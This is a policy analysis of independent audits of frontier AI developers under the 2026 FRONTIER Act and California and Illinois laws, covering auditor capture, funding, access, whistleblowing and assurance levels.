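The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether their precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This second check goes well beyond Illinois's compliance audit, but an IVO would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against uncertain benefits.

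Under the bill, IVOs could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers would publish redacted reports of their compliance audits.

The bill also has the strongest checks on auditors. A new Commerce Department official would license IVOs and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection. The IVO could keep its licence if it showed that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. GAO would report to Congress each year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

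A draft that circulated in June would have shielded the IVOs from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The sponsors' summary of the July bill lists no such protection for auditors or developers.

If the bill passes, it will bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for third-party audits of catastrophic risk, and the summary lists Illinois's law as one of its targets. The federal system would then displace state audit requirements, which would benefit the public if the federal IVOs were good. But if the Commerce Department licensed lenient ones, no state could require another audit.

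### Pledges and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic then announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

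Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to test parts of the arrangement with their own money. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

President Trump's one-page accord with technology companies, also from September, encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC notes that the push for outside evaluators has not settled who will fund them, how much access they will get or whom they will report to.

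| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses and pays | What the public sees | Who checks the auditor | Legal effect of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | The company, if it wants an audit | Criteria for auditors, not audit results | A state agency | Courts may consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registry due by January 2029 | The company | Auditors' details, not their reports | A state agency or the accountancy board | None stated |
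| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | The company | Summary and redacted report | Nobody named | No relief from other duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The company, from licensed IVOs if it is very large | Redacted compliance audit | Commerce Department | None in the sponsors' summary |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Left to the company | Not settled | Nobody named | None |
| Company pledges | Anthropic has named Faculty; OpenAI was finalising contracts in October | The company, though some nonprofits may pay their own way | Not settled | Nobody named | None |

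California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies developing the most powerful AI systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

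Both accounts could describe the same conduct, since giving an evaluator confidential information involves both speaking to an evaluator and breaking a confidentiality rule. Without knowing what the three shared, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable policy or punished people for being frank. Balesni and OpenAI both have an interest in how people see his dismissal.

Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs, for whatever reason, may tell evaluators less. Evaluators could then be less likely to detect problems, even if their budget and formal access stayed the same. The new laws offer employees only limited help. Illinois's act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside auditors as recipients. The state amended its general Whistleblower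 Act at the same time, which may protect some conversations with auditors. California's AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees, not those of the company under audit.

### Whether competing auditors would sell leniency

The main case for licensed private auditors comes from Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman. It was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and it helped draft the FRONTIER Act. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic had proposed a similar system in 2023. Under such a system, the government decides what level of safety it wants, and licensed private organisations compete to find the best ways to check whether companies achieve it.

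Supporters expect licensed private auditors to keep up with the technology better than detailed rules would. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing auditors instead of writing technical standards into law. Freedman also argued that private verification could "insulate the facts" from politics. That argument is somewhat stronger now that the White House has told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, but a government that licenses private auditors can put pressure on them too.

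In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that competition would weaken audits by independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers would choose the quickest and cheapest IVO, so IVOs would do the minimum that the government required. He compares them with the credit rating agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and if one agency would not give a package the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

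Scholl adds that the people who buy AI systems may not correct this. Someone buying a building usually wants strict fire inspections, because a fire would destroy their own property. A company buying an AI system bears only part of the harm if the system helps cause a catastrophe, so it may prefer a developer that spends less on safety and more on features. Brundage is more hopeful, and expects insurers and large customers to demand audits to protect themselves. That is plausible for ordinary business losses, but their demands would do less about a disaster that mostly harmed other people.

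Freedman agrees with much of Scholl's diagnosis. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". They disagree about whether the threat of losing a licence would stop this.

An example with invented numbers shows when that threat would make strictness more profitable. Suppose a lenient auditor earns $5 million a year and a strict one, with fewer clients, earns $2 million, or $20 million over ten years. The lenient auditor earns more if it keeps its licence for more than four years. If only a catastrophe would reveal its leniency, it may well keep the licence for all ten years and earn $50 million. But if re-checks give it a 30% chance of losing the licence at the end of each year, it can expect to earn only about $16 million over the ten years, which is less than the strict auditor earns.

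The FRONTIER Act's revocation rule is therefore a partial answer to Scholl. It would work if officials regularly tested the IVOs' judgements, for example by giving them models with known faults, but much less well if officials waited for something to go wrong. Officials would also have to be willing to use the rule. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few, and officials would have the same excuse if there were only a handful of competent AI auditors.

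Two of Scholl's other objections apply less to the laws of 2026. He criticises a system that developers join voluntarily in return for partial protection from lawsuits. California's law is voluntary, but lawmakers removed the presumption that would have given developers most of that protection. The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs compulsory for the largest developers. His central objection still applies to both, because the developer chooses its own auditor.

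The small number of clients could make the problem worse than it was for the rating agencies. If an auditor has six clients of equal size, losing one costs it a sixth of its revenue.

### What more money would change

Scholl attributes the rating agencies' bad ratings to their desire to keep their share of a booming market, rather than to a lack of money. A larger budget would not have removed that incentive. If AI auditors got more money through higher fees from developers, losing a client would cost them more, which could make them more lenient.

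An auditor has to find faults and then report them, and a larger budget mainly helps with finding them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor finds 80% of serious faults but reports only half of those, or 40% of all serious faults. Doubling its staff might raise the share it finds to 95%, and the share it reports to 47.5%. If independent funding instead led it to report 90% of the faults it finds, it would report 72% of all serious faults with its original staff. An auditor that finds very little would gain more from extra staff.

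Evaluators with independent funding still depend on AI companies for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". METR admitted to a similar worry in its report on OpenAI's agents, although it had taken no payment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no editorial control over an earlier METR report on risks at those companies, but they could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed (METR, 2026).

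A legal right of access would help, but Illinois gives it to whichever auditor the company has hired that year, so an auditor that asks awkward questions can lose both its contract and its access. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September proposing that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as internal safety staff, along with full editorial control. A company would then find it harder to hide a fault by dropping one group.

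Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. Gujarat's reform combined such a pool with random assignment. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve AI auditing. But auditors could still compete for bonuses based on accuracy, as they did in Gujarat. Accuracy is harder to measure in AI audits, however. Re-checkers in Gujarat could sample the same chimney again, whereas two AI auditors might both miss a fault that nobody knows how to test for.

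Funding therefore resolves Scholl's objection only if it comes from someone other than the developer and comes with a secure right of access. Auditors would still need enough of it, because an independent auditor with guaranteed access and only three staff would report honestly but find very little.

### When auditors find a fault

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, raised different objections in a September 2026 paper. It warned of capture, in which a body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies because newcomers struggle to meet them. It also noted that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

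Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed California's two laws, and OpenAI supports the federal proposal for IVOs. This fits the worry about capture, but companies may also support audits because they want them to work. The worry about moats is weaker for the FRONTIER Act, whose IVO requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. The objection about civil rights is harder to answer. The catastrophes covered by Illinois's act and the federal bill involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An AI system that discriminated against thousands of tenants would fall outside that definition, so a clean report on catastrophic risk would not cover it.

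Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, also argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour unless other tools back them up. Evidence from Gujarat supports her, since honest audits there changed little where the regulator rarely imposed penalties. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Illinois's act, the auditor recommends improvements and the company decides whether to make them, though it can be fined for breaking its own framework.

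Compulsory audits have a drawback too. Matt O'Shaughnessy, also of CDT, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they need an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Voluntary audits may get more cooperation, but the companies with the most to hide can refuse them.

### Grading the audits

When AVERI launched, it published a framework by Brundage and 47 co-authors. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information, and it proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

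Level 1 roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders do limited testing with restricted access to the model. Much of their evidence is therefore likely to be the model's replies and documents the company chooses to supply. Level 4 is "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough for governments to base an international agreement on it. Those governments would have to allow for deliberate cheating, so the auditor could not depend on evidence the company had selected. Auditors presumably need to see more non-public information at each step from Level 1 to Level 4.

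Grading audits by level could remove a good deal of false assurance. Suppose 20% of models have a serious fault, a Level 1 audit finds 15% of such faults and a Level 4 audit finds 90%. After a clean report, the chance that a model has a serious fault is 17.5% at Level 1 and 2.4% at Level 4. Someone who hears only that a model passed an independent audit, and assumes a Level 1 audit was Level 4, underestimates the risk by about 15 percentage points. The label "Level 1" would prevent that mistake if the reader knew what it meant.

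But a level describes the auditor's access and methods, not the share of faults that such audits find. The 15% and 90% in this example are guesses, and readers of a real report would have to guess too. The nuclear inspectors' two grades of conclusion have the same weakness. A single level also can't show differences in scope. METR's investigators had much deeper access to some parts of OpenAI than to others, so any one level would have overstated some of their work or understated the rest.

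Credit ratings were also grades, and agencies misled investors by awarding AAA too easily. Assurance levels would be harder to inflate because they grade the audit rather than the product. A regulator could check in an afternoon whether an auditor had examined a model's weights, whereas rating a package of loans as safe required a forecast. The regulator would still have to check, because an auditor competing for clients could gain by calling a Level 1 audit Level 2.

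Any grade would be more useful with a published list of what the auditor did not examine. California's AB 1405 already requires auditors to write such a list, and lawmakers could require companies to publish it.
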